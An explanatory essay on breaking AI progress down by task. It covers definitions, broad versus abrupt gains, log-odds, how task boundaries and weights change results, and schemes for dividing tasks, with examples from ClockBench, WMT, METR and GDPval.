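# Breaking AI progress down by task: how to divide tasks, and how to tell broad gains from sudden ones

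## What it means to break AI progress down by task

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) mostly by giving successive models the same tests and comparing the scores. They can combine the scores from many tests into a single number, or they can break progress down by task, which means tracking each kind of work separately, such as translating a contract, fixing a bug or reading a chart. Tracking tasks separately takes more effort, and it can be hard to decide what counts as one kind of work. But a single number can rise by ten points in very different ways, and the differences matter to anyone who wants to know how the next model will affect a particular job.

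### Five terms and one clock

A *task* is a kind of work with a stated input, permitted tools, a time or cost limit, and a rule for success. For example, telling the time from an analog clock becomes a task once someone specifies these. The model might get one picture, no tools, and a single attempt, and succeed only if it reads every hand correctly. Allowing the model to crop and enlarge the picture would make it a different task.

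An *item* is one instance of a task, such as reading a particular clock that shows ten past four. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. One example is ClockBench, which Alek Safar released in September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, Safar made 180 clocks from 36 face designs, wrote 720 questions about them, and built everything from scratch to avoid overlap with the models' training data. Each clock has four questions, and ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* lists the four kinds: read the time (or say that the clock shows an impossible one), add or subtract an amount of time, turn one hand by a given angle, and convert New York time to the time somewhere else. Strictly, ClockBench therefore contains four tasks, though its headline score covers only the questions about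 reading the time.

A *capability* is whatever in a model explains, or researchers think explains, its success on a group of tasks. Researchers infer capabilities from scores because they can't observe them directly, and the same scores can have more than one explanation. A model that misreads clocks may be unable to keep track of angles and positions in a picture, or it may have seen too few clocks. Only the first explanation gives reason to expect that a model that gets better at reading clocks will also get better at reading pressure gauges and assembly diagrams. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Fu and colleagues trained models further on 5,000 synthetic clock pictures. The models improved on familiar clock styles but still failed on real photographs and on clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands, so a shortage of clocks is at most a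 partial explanation.

A *progress curve* plots performance on a task against release date, model size or training compute (the amount of calculation used to train the model). The best model on ClockBench scored 13.3% in September 2025 and 50.6% in March 2026. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports a best score of 66.7% by September 2026. People score about 90%, though that figure was originally based on only five participants.

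### Jaggedness

*Jaggedness* is unevenness in a model's performance across tasks, usually by comparison with people doing the same tasks. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index illustrated it with clock reading. Google's Gemini Deep Think had reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, working in ordinary language within the contest's time limit, but the best model on ClockBench read only 50.6% of the clocks correctly. (The chapter's highlights give 50.1%, which doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 180 clocks.) Models also made larger mistakes than people did. When they misread a clock, their median error was roughly one to three hours, compared with three minutes for people.

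That comparison sets one company's model against another's, so it describes the best of the field rather than any single system. Single systems are uneven too. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by human votes on their answers, but it read only 8.9% of the clocks correctly.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues introduced the image of a jagged edge in 2023, when they described a "jagged technological frontier" after a field experiment with management consultants. AI improved the consultants' results on some realistic tasks and worsened them on others that looked similar. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively, because its user cannot easily tell where its error rate is high.

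Specific examples go out of date quickly, as the later clock scores show. A newer one comes from a November 2026 benchmark in which language models control a simulated humanoid robot. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) reports that all nine models earned full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse, but none put any laundry into the washing machine. The top model's average score of 71 out of 100 includes both results.

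### How many tasks, and how fast

Suppose existing AI models score 20% on each of four tasks. A new model, A, scores 40% on all four, and another, B, scores 100% on one and 20% on the rest. Both average 40%, so a chart of averages would show the same 20-point gain for each. It would not show that A still fails more often than it succeeds on every task, while B does one task without fail but is no better at the other three.

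A's gain is *broad* because it reaches most tasks, while B's is *concentrated* because it reaches only a few. Either kind can be *gradual*, building up over many successive models, or *abrupt*, arriving between one model and the next. If models scoring 25%, 30% and 35% on all four tasks had come between the 20% model and A, A's gain would be broad and gradual. If A had come straight after the 20% model, the same gain would be broad and abrupt.

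| | Gradual | Abrupt |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad** | All four tasks climb from 20% to 40% in small steps | All four tasks go from 20% to 40% in one release |
| **Concentrated** | One task climbs from 20% to 100% in small steps; three stay put | One task goes from 20% to 100% in one release; three stay put |

Discussions of AI often treat how broad a gain is and how sudden it is as a single question. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) puts both on one scale, from "crashing waves", in which abilities jump abruptly across narrow sets of tasks, to "rising tides", in which they improve continuously and broadly. Studies disagree about which end recent progress is closer to. The scale is useful, but it omits the other two combinations in the table. Gains could be narrow and gradual, as when a company improves one skill over ten releases, or broad and sudden, as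 when a new training method improves nearly every skill at once.

Whether progress looks gradual also depends on what it is plotted against, such as time or compute. If developers suddenly use far more compute, scores may rise sharply over time but still fall exactly on the trend between compute and scores in earlier models.

### The logistic curve and log-odds

Percentages are an awkward scale for judging the size of a gain. A model that goes from 50% to 59% and one that goes from 90% to 99% have both gained nine points, but the first has removed less than a fifth of its failures and the second has removed nine-tenths.

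Many studies therefore convert percentages to log-odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that succeeds 80% of the time has odds of four to one. The *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds, or ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) for a chance of success *p*.

| Chance of success | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 to 19 | −2.9 |
| 12% | 1 to 7.4 | −2 |
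| 27% | 1 to 2.7 | −1 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 73% | 2.7 to 1 | 1 |
| 88% | 7.4 to 1 | 2 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 2.9 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.6 |

Each extra unit of log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The scale has no top or bottom, so a perfect score has no finite log-odds.

The *logistic curve* converts log-odds *x* back into a chance of success, 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)). Plotted against log-odds, the chance of success forms a stretched S that is steepest at 50% and nearly flat close to 0% and 100%. Suppose the log-odds on some task rise by one unit with every new model, from −4 to 4. The scores would be 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. Every step is the same size in log-odds, but the first adds about three percentage points and the steps on either side of 50% add about 23 each. Someone looking only at the percentages could easily mistake the middle of that run for a breakthrough.

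Readers need the same arithmetic to interpret published results. Mertens and colleagues asked experienced workers to rate models' output on job tasks, and found that the log-odds of acceptable work fall by 0.27 for every tenfold increase in the time the task takes a person. That decline lowers a 60% success rate by 6.6 percentage points, but would lower a 95% rate by only about 1.5.

Models A and B tie in average percentage, but B is well ahead in average log-odds. Moving from 20% to 40% is a gain of about 1.0 in log-odds, and A makes it on all four tasks. If B's perfect score is entered as 99%, to keep its log-odds finite, B gains about 6.0 on one task, which is 1.5 averaged over the four. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no choice of scale really settles such comparisons. A degree Celsius is always the same amount of extra heat, whereas AI capability has no unit that always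 stands for the same amount of improvement.

### Why forecasters care

One reason to break progress down by task is to judge how much warning developers will get of dangerous capabilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI. The plan assumes that general capabilities will not leap as compute, data and research effort grow, so developers could test their safeguards on each generation of models before a much stronger one exists. It allows for some sudden gains, provided they are "not too large", "not too frequent" and "not too general". Breadth matters because real work, including the complex plans behind the worst harms, draws on many skills, and a model that suddenly improves at one will probably still fail at the others.

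They searched for cases where a model went from chance to above 90% on a single task in one step and found only a few. One was GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect, a set of questions about whether a bet was worth taking, regardless of its outcome. That gain was abrupt and concentrated. Their plan could not easily handle gains in the broad and abrupt corner of the table. Even under their assumption that progress is smooth relative to effort, it could still arrive very fast if AI speeds up AI research.

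If AI progress comes in what Mertens and colleagues call crashing waves, workers in an exposed job would see models go from nearly always failing at their tasks to nearly always succeeding within a short period. A rising tide would give workers and governments longer to react, but it would affect more kinds of text-based work.

Forecasters also want to know whether one trend can stand for many, which would make their job much easier. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses models' scores on many benchmarks to place them on a single capability scale, then extends the trend three years ahead. The same method would have slightly underestimated progress after September 2024 if it had used only the data available then. The research group Epoch AI keeps a similar index, and its best score has risen in a straight line by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That is good evidence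 of gradual progress, but it doesn't by itself establish that the progress is broad. Different patterns of gains across tasks can produce the same average, as with A and B.

In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee split Epoch's index by field and found that the overall ranking did not hold in every field. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics. In software engineering, however, Astra scored 164 and Fable scored 167. A company that used the overall ranking to choose a model for writing code would have picked the one with the lower software engineering score.

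It also matters whether a weak skill will catch up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains that a system that beats people in 80% of domains may be very close to matching them everywhere or very far from it, depending on what is in the remaining 20%. Some weak skills have caught up considerably. Scores on clock reading rose from 13.3% to 66.7% in a year. In another Epoch test, models compare photographs of half-built IKEA furniture with the instructions and look for the mistake. The best score rose from 28% in November 2025 to 80% in September 2026, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *让 AI 学会“挑刺”*.

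Models remain far behind people on other tasks. Humanity's Sixth Sense is a benchmark of 522 questions about images and video clips that people answer by intuition, such as whether a car will fit through a gap or who in a room holds unspoken authority. People score 93.1% and the best of 25 models scores 53.6%, according to the Russian-language report *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026). The report attributes 94% of the errors analysed to visual cues that the models missed, and adds that letting models reason for longer did not help.

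This gap may not close the way the clock gap has been closing. Illingworth attributes the progress on clocks to the fact that a clock face has a right answer and anyone can generate as many labelled examples as they like. *State Beyond Appearance* (2026), a study of how models read dials, also notes that targeted training data can improve the skill. A program can draw and correctly label a million clocks overnight, but nobody has a comparably easy way to produce examples of rooms reliably labelled with who is in charge.

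## Deciding where one task ends and another begins

Two analysts can both track "translation" but measure very different work. One might have models translate news articles and count the errors, while the other has them translate novels and asks readers which version they would rather keep reading. Each analyst has to define what counts as translation before they can tell whether progress on it is gradual or abrupt.

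A workable procedure is to write down the four parts of a task's definition (input, tools, time or cost limit, and rule for success) and the people the AI is compared with. If any of these five things changes, the task is a different one, even if its name stays the same.

### Five things to write down

A task's input includes any background that comes with it. In the speech part of the 2025 contest run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), entrants received a video clip and an uncorrected automatic transcript. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that the people who translated the Czech clips first corrected the transcript by watching the video. Speech got the lowest scores of any type of text, and the organisers think transcription errors were probably the reason. With a corrected transcript, the same systems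 would have been doing a different and probably easier task.

Tools matter as much. In *Towards a Theory of Causally Grounded Tasks*, Belenchia (2021) counts the performer's body as part of the task, so washing dishes by sight and washing them by touch alone are two tasks. The software around a language model is its closest equivalent to a body. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but 70.3% in the standard one.

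Limits on time and resources decide which solutions count. Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016), in *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, describe a toy car that must travel eight metres over a frictionless surface within five seconds and have fuel left on arrival. It starts with 10 joules of fuel and can burn up to 10 joules a second. At full power it runs out of fuel after one second and coasts to the target, arriving at 2.863 seconds with an empty tank. At 0.15 joules a second it arrives with 8.52 joules left, but takes 9.865 seconds. Both attempts fail, but dropping either condition would let one of them pass. A steady 1.5 joules a second would meet both conditions, with the car arriving in about 4.6 seconds with about 3.1 joules left.

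Tests of AI agents have limits like these too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes tests, mostly of software work, that limit the time and tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) for each attempt. Raising either limit could turn failures into successes without any change in the model.

The scoring method can change which system ranks first. In WMT's English to Egyptian Arabic contest, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on automatic measures, but professional annotators gave it 3.2 out of 100, against 77.0 for GPT-4.1 and 78.5 for a human translation. Systems asked for Egyptian Arabic tend to write Modern Standard Arabic instead, and the organisers point out that automatic measures usually don't account for which language the translation should be in. If the dialect matters, translation scored by these measures is a different task from translation scored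 by the annotators.

The required success rate is also part of the scoring rule. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) notes that the best model in METR's original study succeeded half the time on software tasks that took people about an hour. At an 80% success rate, the length fell to about 15 minutes, and Ho's rough extrapolation to 99% put it below one minute. Those lengths are long out of date, but someone who needs 99% reliability still has a different task from the one measured at a 50% success rate.

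The last thing to write down is who the humans in the comparison are. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the human translation from English into Maasai, by 9.8 to 9.6 out of 100, but WMT's organisers call the quality in Maasai "largely unusable", so beating the human score there doesn't show that the model translates well. WMT's human translators are professionals, but their work doesn't necessarily get the checking that a sworn translation or a published novel gets. METR hires skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, but they are new to each task. METR therefore suggests reading "a two-hour task" as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the project might need far less time.

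### How finely to cut

Translation can be split by language pair, type of text and required quality. The table shows the best score in WMT's 2025 contest for translation from English into each of three languages.

| Into | Literary | Social media | News | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian (Cyrillic) | 98.6 | 96.0 | 93.5 | 89.5 |
| Russian | 94.8 | 83.7 | 83.6 | 77.0 |
| Maasai | 17.5 | 10.9 | 8.8 | 8.7 |

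Kocmi and colleagues warn against direct comparisons between languages, because the annotators and the competing systems differed. The gap between Serbian and Russian is therefore weak evidence, but those differences can hardly explain the gap between either language and Maasai. Comparisons along a row are safer, and the Russian scores vary by almost 18 points.

The table also needs some care because WMT ranks human translations alongside machine translations, so a best score may belong to a human translation. A machine came first overall in these three languages. For Icelandic, the same set of best scores gives an average of 87.5, which matches the human translation, while the best machine scored 77.6.

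Literary text comes out as the easiest kind, a surprising result that WMT's test design helps explain. The English source was two chapters of one amateur story, and WMT did not filter it for difficulty as it did the news, speech and social media texts. The annotators also marked errors, so a dull translation could score well if it had none.

*AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) instead tested which translation readers preferred. Fifteen keen readers were given the openings of 15 recent novels in French, Polish and Japanese, about 8,000 words each, in both the published English translation and one made by AI agents. Comparing short passages side by side, they preferred the human version in 522 of 772 cases. After reading whole excerpts, they chose it in 19 of 30, which could easily be chance. Every automatic measure favoured the AI. The languages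 and systems differ from WMT's, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring rule. But "translate fiction without marked errors" and "translate fiction so that readers prefer it to the published version" are clearly separate tasks, and only the first looks nearly finished.

Splitting WMT's 30 language pairs by four types of text and three levels of quality would make 360 tasks, with little evidence for each. The English literary set had 85 passages, and annotators saw about half of them. If a system passed 80% of 42 passages, the margin of error would be about 12 points either way even if the passages were independent, and passages from a single story are not. Scoring can also become less reliable. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that human annotators agree much less when they classify errors in fine detail, and when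 they work on languages with little available text.

A task is worth splitting if each part still has enough items to support a score, and either the parts progress differently or knowing their separate scores would change what someone does.

Separate tasks can also be mistaken for one long task. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time without talking to each other. By the same test, translating 300 unrelated product labels is one small task repeated 300 times. But translating a novel in which chapter 30 relies on a pun in chapter 2 is one long task, and a model that translates every page well in isolation may still fail at it.

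### What a smooth total can hide

Suppose an analyst pools 100 subtasks into one task, and models go from 0% to 100% on each subtask in a single step. If those steps are spread evenly over 50 months, models master two subtasks a month, and the pooled score rises by two points a month. If the steps all fall within three months, the pooled score rises from 0% to 100% in that time. The table adds a third case, in which scores on every subtask rise slowly.

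| Month | Sudden steps, spread over 50 months | Sudden steps, all in months 25 to 27 | Every subtask climbing two points a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 24 | 48% | 0% | 48% |
| 25 | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 26 | 52% | 67% | 52% |
| 27 | 54% | 100% | 54% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The subtasks improve suddenly in both of the first two cases, but the totals look very different. The first total is identical to the third, where the subtasks improve smoothly. A smooth total therefore doesn't show that its parts improved smoothly. In the first case, someone whose whole job is one of the hundred subtasks would face a sudden change even though the total is smooth.

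A sudden total is more informative. Either many subtasks moved at about the same time, or one that carried a lot of weight did.

Scores on the individual subtasks distinguish the first case from the third. At month 25 the pooled score is 50% in both, but in the first case half the subtasks are finished and half are at zero, while in the third all hundred are at 50%. METR's data on OpenAI's GPT-5 look more like the first. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, only about 3% of tasks would have come out as all successes or all failures.

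That shows that the tasks differed greatly in difficulty for GPT-5, but not that any of them flipped suddenly. To show that, someone would have to run the same tasks on a series of models released close together. Real cases may also lie in between. If each subtask took ten months to climb and two started every month, about 20 would be partway up at any time in the middle of the run, and the total would still rise by two points a month.

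### Weights and double counting

A pooled score is a weighted average. With scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ on *n* tasks, and weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ that add up to 1, it is *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) describes this average as a model's expected performance on a task drawn from some distribution, so changing the distribution changes the score.

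Suppose a translation agency has 90 birth certificates and 10 technical manuals to translate. Each certificate takes ten minutes and earns $50. Each manual takes eight and a half hours and earns $550. An AI system can translate all the certificates but none of the manuals.

| Weighted by | Share AI can do now | Gain if it masters manuals |
|---|---|---|
| Number of jobs | 90% | 10 points |
| Working hours | 15% | 85 points |
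| Fees | 45% | 55 points |

The same new model would look like a small final improvement on one chart and a large, sudden one on another, depending on how each chart weights the jobs. Hours are the natural weight for a question about staffing, and fees for one about revenue. Counting every job equally is fine for checking whether a new model beats the old one on a particular set of jobs, but it is not a neutral default, because it gives the most influence to whichever kind of job the test's makers collected most of. WMT's rankings average over passages without adjusting for type of text, and the organisers kept the types similar in size so that none would dominate.

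Whatever the weights, very different models can still tie on average, as models A and B did. Dhar and colleagues recommend plotting success against difficulty to distinguish a model that fails only on trivial tasks from one that fails only on the hardest. But the curve depends on the measure of difficulty, which someone still has to choose.

Overlapping tasks distort the weights in an average, and the distortion is easy to miss. WMT's 30 language pairs include English to Serbian in Cyrillic script and English to Serbian in Latin script. The two alphabets correspond almost letter for letter, so an average over all 30 pairs would count nearly the same work twice. Similarly, all four ClockBench tasks depend on the position of the hands, so an equally weighted average would count clock reading as part of each task.

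When tasks overlap, an analyst can have them share a single weight, or calculate the total with and without the duplicates. If the total hardly changes, the overlap doesn't matter much.

### When the task changes under the same name

Tests tend to get harder as AI improves, because a test that every leading system passes can't rank them. But a progress curve that spans these changes combines improvement in AI with the rise in test difficulty.

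WMT's main contest used to be about news. WMT (2026) now describes it as a test of general translation ability across many languages, genres and media. In 2025 the organisers selected harder texts with a program that predicts difficulty, and took their English news only from opinion pieces. For 2026, Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that texts would come with instructions on how to translate them, and WMT counts failing to follow them as an error. A translation that would have earned full marks in 2024 could lose points in 2026 for being more formal than the instructions asked. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from the company Cohere, describes the older WMT24++ test as much easier than the 2026 one and mostly solved by the best systems.

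*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) goes further and collects only texts that machines mistranslate. It has 3,456 inputs in 109 languages. A contributor submits a text with a correct translation and rules for judging other translations, and the submission qualifies only if at least eight of ten machine translations break a rule. One English sentence mentions two nurses who share the men's 100-metre world record. The nurses must be men, but Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used the feminine Czech word for "nurse".

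Scores on a test built like this start low because of how its makers chose the items. Zouhar and colleagues say explicitly that they did not design it to estimate the quality a typical user gets. Systems can therefore fail often on this test even though WMT24++ is nearly solved, and joining the two sets of scores into one curve would falsely show a collapse in translation quality.

The fix is to run several older models on the new test, so that both versions have some models in common. This is expensive with human scoring, because annotators have to judge the old translations again alongside the new ones. Researchers can't reuse the old scores because, as Zouhar and colleagues point out, scores from separate rounds of annotation are not on the same scale.

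### Work cut out of its surroundings

To turn a piece of work into a test item, someone has to put everything the model needs into the prompt, and gathering that information was often most of the original work.

Ho uses email as an example. Models write plausible emails faster than any person, and most emails take a person well under an hour, so models would have easily passed a test of email writing even in 2025. Ho went through some real ones: a chat about a possible job, a follow-up to an earlier conversation about a project, and a request for feedback. To answer them, a model would have needed to know what people had said in person and what Ho wanted. A test item that supplies those facts measures drafting, but not finding the facts or deciding what to do about them. The self-contained prompts in Mertens and colleagues' survey of workers may leave out the same work.

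METR acknowledges that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, with clear goals and results that a program can score. It found that AI agents perform substantially worse when their work is scored holistically.

Dividing work into smaller pieces doesn't solve the problem. Ho considers the argument that an AI able to do every one-second task could do all the work in the economy, since any job is a series of seconds. But each second of a job depends on the ones before it, so once the job is split up, someone has to carry context between the pieces and work out which one caused a failure. Carrying that context is itself a task, and no one's list of tasks includes it.

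A self-contained test is still useful if its name accurately describes the task. "Draft a reply from a supplied brief" is a real task on which progress can be tracked, but labeling it "handle email" is misleading.

### Attempts at a theory of tasks

In other kinds of engineering, designers can say how two tests are related. For example, an aircraft engineer who changes the wind speed in a simulation knows what that change means physically. Thórisson and colleagues argued in 2016 that AI had no comparable way to relate a result on one task to a result on another. They wanted a theory for comparing tasks, describing them at different levels of detail, estimating the time and energy they need, measuring their complexity, breaking them into parts and building new ones.

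One proposal describes a world by its variables, the rules by which those variables change, a starting state, the values each variable can take, and any relations that always hold. A problem consists of a starting state, goal states to reach and failure states to avoid. It becomes a task when someone assigns it to an agent, and how they communicate it is part of the task. A model that gets full instructions and one that must learn from rewards are therefore doing different tasks, even if the goal is the same.

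Belenchia tries to separate a task's *intricacy*, which is based on the causal steps between actions and goals, from its *difficulty*, which depends on who is doing the task. Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, had already defined difficulty as the logarithm of the number of computational steps it takes to find and check an acceptable way of doing the task.

One of Belenchia's principles, that adding irrelevant elements doesn't create a new task, is a poor fit for measuring AI. If a light comes on when three switches are in the right positions, adding 997 switches connected to nothing leaves the task the same by this principle, though a beginner may find it harder. But if a page of irrelevant text in the prompt lowers a language model's score, testers should count the versions with and without that page as different tasks and plot a separate curve for each.

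None of this yet gives a common unit for comparing translation with bug fixing. Thórisson and colleagues said that the theory they wanted did not exist, and Belenchia said the same five years later. The worked examples are tasks such as driving a toy car and balancing a pole on a cart, where a few equations describe everything that matters, but nobody can write such equations for whether a novel reads well. This work is still useful for its habit of treating the starting state, equipment, resource limits and instructions as parts of the task.

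### Checking someone else's boundary

These questions are worth putting to any chart of AI progress on a named task.

1. Could a stranger rerun the test from the description? If the tools, the limits or the number of attempts are missing, treat the score as belonging to an unknown task.
2. Did the people and the models start with the same material? If not, find out which side had the advantage.
3. Who were the people, and how good was their work in absolute terms?
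4. Could an output get full marks and still be useless to the person who needs it?
5. How many items lie behind each task, and from how many separate sources? Forty passages from one story are closer to one source than to forty.
6. Are there separate scores for the subtasks, and repeated attempts at each item? Without them, a smooth curve says nothing about whether the parts were smooth.
7. Does the conclusion survive a different set of weights, such as hours in place of items?
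8. Would success on one task on the list guarantee most of another?
9. Did the items, instructions or scoring change partway along the curve? If so, look for models that took both versions.
10. What did the test's makers have to find out, decide or tidy up before the model saw the prompt? Whatever they did is work that the score leaves out.

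## Choosing a scheme for dividing tasks

After defining where one task ends, an analyst still has to decide which tasks to track and how to group them. Analysts commonly start from the jobs people do, the abilities a task demands, or the test items. This choice can determine in advance whether a gain looks broad. For example, if a new model gets much better at spotting what is missing from long documents, the gain looks broad when tasks are grouped by occupation, because it affects dozens of occupations, but narrow when they are grouped by ability, because it involves perhaps only one or two.

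### Starting from occupations

The US Department of Labor maintains the Occupational Information Network, or O*NET, a public database of about 900 occupations. Its most detailed level has roughly 19,000 task statements, each written for a single occupation. About 2,000 "detailed work activities" group similar statements across occupations. These fall under about 330 broader activities, which fall under 41 very general ones, such as getting information. Workers and other experts rate how important each task is and how often it comes up.

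To use O*NET, an analyst chooses occupations, takes their task statements, assesses how well AI does each one, and adds up the results with weights such as wages or employment. The assessment is the hard part. Mertens and colleagues surveyed workers, and three other well-known projects each used a different method.

In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock had human raters and GPT-4 judge each task from its description. A task counted as exposed if access to a language model, or to software built on one, would cut the time it takes a person by at least half. AI could affect at least 10% of the tasks of about 80% of US workers, and at least half the tasks of about 19%, according to the economics newsletter aleximas, which describes this as their headline finding in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* About 15% of all tasks met the standard with a language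 model alone, and between 47% and 56% did with extra software. Nobody had a model attempt the tasks, so exposure ratings are forecasts of where AI could help and can't serve as scores on a progress curve.

Anthropic's Economic Index, which began in February 2025, tracks what people use AI for. Anthropic samples conversations with its Claude models, and Claude matches each one to the closest O*NET task. In the first report, about 37% of conversations matched tasks from computer and mathematical occupations, and 36% of occupations showed some use in at least a quarter of their tasks. By January 2026 the share of occupations had risen to 49%, but the later figure pools several samples, and pooling can only add tasks. The index measures use, which is only loosely related to success. People may keep asking for help with a task that Claude does badly, or never ask about one that it does well.

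OpenAI's GDPval (September 2025) comes closest to a test. OpenAI picked 44 well-paid, mostly digital occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals averaging 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. Other professionals then compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. These figures pool all 44 occupations, so an analyst would need the scores for each occupation to tell whether the gain was broad.

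Dividing work by occupation suits questions about jobs, because wage and employment statistics already use occupations. But O*NET describes work as people do it, which makes it harder to apply to machines. Its statement about reviewing legal documents does not specify the input, tools, time limit or rule for success, so it covers both a two-minute check and a month of work. O*NET also leaves out work that nobody is paid to do. For example, no company employs people to reread every complaint it received in the last ten years, because that would cost too much, but a model could do it overnight.

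Adding up tasks can mislead too. aleximas points out that exposure indexes usually treat the tasks in a job as separable, so automating one doesn't change the value of the others. But in many jobs every part has to go right. If a job has five steps and a system does each correctly 90% of the time, independently, it gets the whole job right only 59% of the time. The number of tasks also matters. A consultant who hands over data analysis still has half a dozen other tasks, but a long-haul truck driver has one main task, and a machine that can do it could replace the driver.

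Occupational lists also separate tasks that may be nearly the same for a model. Summarising a patient's notes and summarising an insurance claim belong to different jobs, but a model that gets better at one will probably get better at the other. Grouping tasks by the abilities they need is meant to put such tasks together.

### Starting from human abilities

Psychologists have been sorting human abilities for over a century. They give many people many tests, then use factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The best-established result is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll scheme. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes it as having a general intelligence factor at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

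*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts this scheme to measure how close AI is to artificial general intelligence, which it defines as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides ten domains, worth ten points each, into narrower abilities and specifies small tests for each ability.

| Domain | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
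|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding connected text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unfamiliar rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Updating a list held in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining a user's corrections | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
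| Visual processing | Noticing what is odd in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quick comparisons and reactions | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The 30-point gain was spread over seven of the ten domains, but 19 of the points came from reasoning, mathematics and auditory processing. The project's page from Hendrycks and colleagues gives scores for only these two models, which isn't enough to tell whether any of the gain was gradual. GPT-5 is also well behind current models.

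One advantage of this scheme is that psychologists developed its structure to describe people, not to settle arguments about AI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that nobody can drop the abilities a system lacks without openly changing the definition. Researchers still choose how to adapt the tests and weight the results, though, and those choices affect the overall score. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the ten domains, because a high score in one can hide a complete lack of ability in another. GPT-5's total of 57, for example, includes a zero for storing new memories.

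The scheme is also a poor guide to how well AI can do people's jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out physical abilities and specialised professional know-how, and they say their score does not directly predict automation. The scheme specifies what to test but has no fixed set of test items. Testers use the best material available at the time, so two teams acting in good faith could get different scores for the same model.

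### Rating what each item demands

Another way to use abilities is to leave the model aside at first and rate the items. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, did this with a system called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". It has 18 scales:

- Eleven cover general abilities: attention and scanning, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, forming and learning concepts, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, knowing what one knows, modelling other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and spatial reasoning.
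- Five cover knowledge: everyday life, the formal, natural and applied sciences, and the social sciences and humanities.
- Two cover other things that make an item hard: how unusual it is and how much material it contains.

A separate rating from 0 to 100 measures how hard the answer is to guess, since a multiple-choice question can be much easier than the same question without options.

The method has four steps.

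1. Experts write a rubric for each scale, with levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, and three example items for each level.
2. A language model rates every item on every scale. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, which made 289,944 ratings.
3. They run a model on the items and fit a logistic curve for each scale, showing how its success rate falls as demand rises. To stop other difficulties from distorting the result, the point for level 3 on one scale uses only items that demand no more than 3 on every other scale. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time.
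4. To predict success on a new item, they rate its demands and feed the ratings to a statistical classifier that they have trained on that model's earlier passes and failures.

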